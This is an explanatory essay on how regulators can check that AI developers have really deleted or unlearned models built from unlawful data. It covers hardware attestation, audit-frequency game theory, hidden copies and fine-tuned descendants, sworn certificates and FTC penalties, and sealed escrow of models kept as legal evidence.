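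*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to tie a language model to its training data. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the records as the training program reads them, and their order doesn't affect the result. The processor then signs a statement linking that fingerprint to the training operation and the resulting model. This added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

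That figure appears to leave out the overhead of the secure hardware itself, since the researchers aimed to add little to the overhead of secure computing on the same machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that secure computing can slow training substantially. Developers with older graphics chips have a bigger problem, because only their main processors have a protected area. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says it is often impractical to train large models entirely inside the protected area, and suggests spot-checking the work of the unprotected chips instead.

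Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers physically with the machine, for example by swapping a chip. This is reasonable when a customer rents a computer from a cloud company, but less so when the developer under investigation owns the building.

Thudi and colleagues point out that even perfect attestation would not rule out forgery. A developer could work out which lawful batches reproduce its old model, then actually train on them. A regulator could make this much harder by choosing the starting weights and data order. Someone would also have to check that the records behind the fingerprint were lawful.

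### How often to audit

Every check costs money, so a regulator must decide how many to make. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this decision as a game between an auditor, such as a data protection authority, and an AI operator whose users have asked it to remove their data.

The operator chooses ε, which limits how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. A smaller ε makes removal more thorough but the model less accurate. The model's error costs the operator Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to be removed and G depends on the model. Halving ε doubles this cost, and doubling η quadruples it.

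The auditor chooses m, the number of inspections, and pays c for each. An operator that fails any inspection fails the audit. If false alarms are negligible, the probability of this is:

1 − e^(−mε)

An operator that fails an inspection pays a fine p and must unlearn again to a required standard. The auditor wants a small ε, but it also wants income from fines and low inspection costs.

Neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own. At that point the number of inspections is:

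m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

The table uses their equations with a fine of 20 times the cost of an inspection. G is 2,000 and the required standard is ε = 0.1, as in their simulations. Fractional numbers of inspections are averages over many audits.

| Share of data to remove | Operator's ε | Inspections | Chance of failing the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 | 63% |
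| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.177 | 7.1 | 72% |

As the share of data to remove grows, the operator removes it less thoroughly to protect the model's accuracy. The auditor inspects more at first, but once the share passes about 4.6%, it inspects less because poor removal is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues call this a paradox, though in this example the number of inspections falls only from 7.4 to 7.1. The drop does not happen if the fine is low.

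Raising the fine makes the operator remove data more thoroughly, but each further increase achieves less. The auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance, because it can then take the operator's reaction into account. Announcing may not help the people whose data is at stake, because an auditor that cares mainly about its budget will announce fewer inspections and accept less thorough removal.

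The first row of the table shows a problem with the model, because an operator that has removed the data more thoroughly than the standard requires still has a 40% chance of a fine. Real regulators impose fines much less often. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine.

The game also assumes that inspections are independent, but repeated tests of the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers calibrated the game on a very small system, with 7,850 weights and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Most importantly, the operator in the game can remove data poorly but cannot fake its answers. An operator that used the trick with the list of pictures might pass any number of inspections, so a regulator needs a reliable test before it decides how often to use it.

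### Copies and descendants

Proving that a whole model is gone is harder still, because a model is a set of files that can be copied. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A regulator can watch an engineer delete the files but cannot rule out an undisclosed copy.

Some copies survive by accident. Companies back up their computers automatically, often to another site, and developers save their models repeatedly during training in case something goes wrong. The SISA system with 20 shards of 50 slices each can leave 1,000 saved models, many of which may contain the unlawful data. An engineer could delete the working model in good faith and forget the backups and earlier saved versions.

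Customers may hold other copies. A developer that offers its model only over the internet can switch it off for everyone, but a customer that has licensed the files runs them on its own machines. The developer can ask for them back if the contract allows it, but then has to take the customer's word. If the developer has published the weights, it will not know whom to ask. The Next Web points out that nobody outside Clarifai knows whether its deleted models survive in licensed copies or derived models.

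An exact copy is easy to recognise by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values, so an examiner who has the original can often identify a fine-tuned descendant by comparing the weights. This does not work for a distilled model trained from random weights. The examiner would have to look for answers similar to the original's, or for training records showing where the distilled model's data came from.

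Encryption could make destruction easier to check. If a developer encrypts a model from the start and decrypts it only inside secure hardware, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless. The regulator then has to account for one key instead of every disk. But this works only if the developer set it up before the dispute and no unencrypted copy exists.

### What a certificate is worth

Regulators mostly rely on the company's word. Cambridge Analytica had to confirm deletion in a sworn statement, and Clarifai sent the FTC a certificate. The FTC says Rite Aid's chief executive must certify every year that the company is following the agency's order.

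Companies may also have to report how they are complying. Everalbum, under its other name, Paravision, told the FTC that its images came only from public datasets, consenting employees and suppliers required to obtain consent. This is useful information about its newer models, but it cannot show that every copy of the old ones is gone.

A certificate's reliability depends on the records behind it. An executive cannot truthfully swear that the company has destroyed every model built "in whole or in part" from certain photographs unless someone recorded which models used them. In a related area, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up, according to HIPAA Journal. The FTC also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order on information security, so the earlier order had apparently not been enough to secure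 compliance.

The FTC can seek a penalty from a company that breaks a final order. Everalbum, for example, owed nothing unless it broke its order, as Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) raised the maximum to $53,088 per violation, and National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) still gave that figure in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, each day a company continues to disobey an order counts as a separate violation.

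A company that secretly kept a model for a year could therefore owe up to $19.4 million. If the model earned $100 million in that time and the chance of discovery was 5%, the expected penalty would be less than $1 million, so the company would make more money by keeping the model and lying about it.

The person who signs may have less reason to lie than the company does, because lying under oath is a crime that can lead to prison, while most of the profit from a hidden model goes to the company. A sworn certificate therefore creates the kind of personal risk that Chicago's narcotics officers faced when they lost evidence. That risk is small if the signer believes what the engineers have said, so an order should also require a statement from the people who deleted the files. Clarifai was not a party to the OkCupid settlement, so the daily penalty probably would not apply to it, but knowingly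 lying to a federal agency would still be a crime.

Certificates work best when someone might contradict them. An engineer who knows about a hidden copy can report it, and a cloud company's records may show that a customer is still paying to store a very large file. A regulator could ask for those records and reward employees who report hidden copies.

### When the model is evidence

Deleting a model can destroy evidence that other people need. An author suing for copyright infringement may want to test whether the model reproduces her book, and a rejected job applicant may want to show that a hiring model scores women lower than men. A defendant may need the original software to challenge a face match. A developer that expects such claims might welcome a deletion order.

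American courts require a party that expects a lawsuit to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic evidence. If the party destroys evidence to keep it from an opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. In Europe, the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

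OpenAI faced such a conflict when the New York Times and other publishers sued it over copyright. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this undermined its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

The simplest way to avoid such a conflict is to postpone deletion until the other cases end, but the developer would then keep the model for years and might go on using it. Alternatively, experts could run an agreed set of tests and save the results before the developer destroys the model. This protects the public sooner, but someone who sues later could not run new tests on it.

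Sealed escrow would preserve the model without leaving it with the developer. The developer would give one encrypted copy to an independent custodian and destroy the rest. The court and the regulator could each hold part of the key, so neither could decrypt the copy alone. Experts would examine the model only on the custodian's computers, with the court's permission, and could take away test results but not the weights.

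Escrow would not weaken deletion as a deterrent, since the developer loses the use of the model either way. It would also help the regulator check compliance, because examiners could compare the sealed original with a suspected descendant, or with a version from which the developer claims to have unlearned the data.

The main risk would fall on the people whose data went into the model, because a thief or a careless custodian could expose that data. That risk may be acceptable for a model trained on pirated novels, but much less so for one that can disclose medical records or abusive images. The court would need to set an end date and review it whenever someone asked for more time. The custodian would destroy the sealed copy when the last case closed, and would have no commercial reason to keep another, as the developer would.
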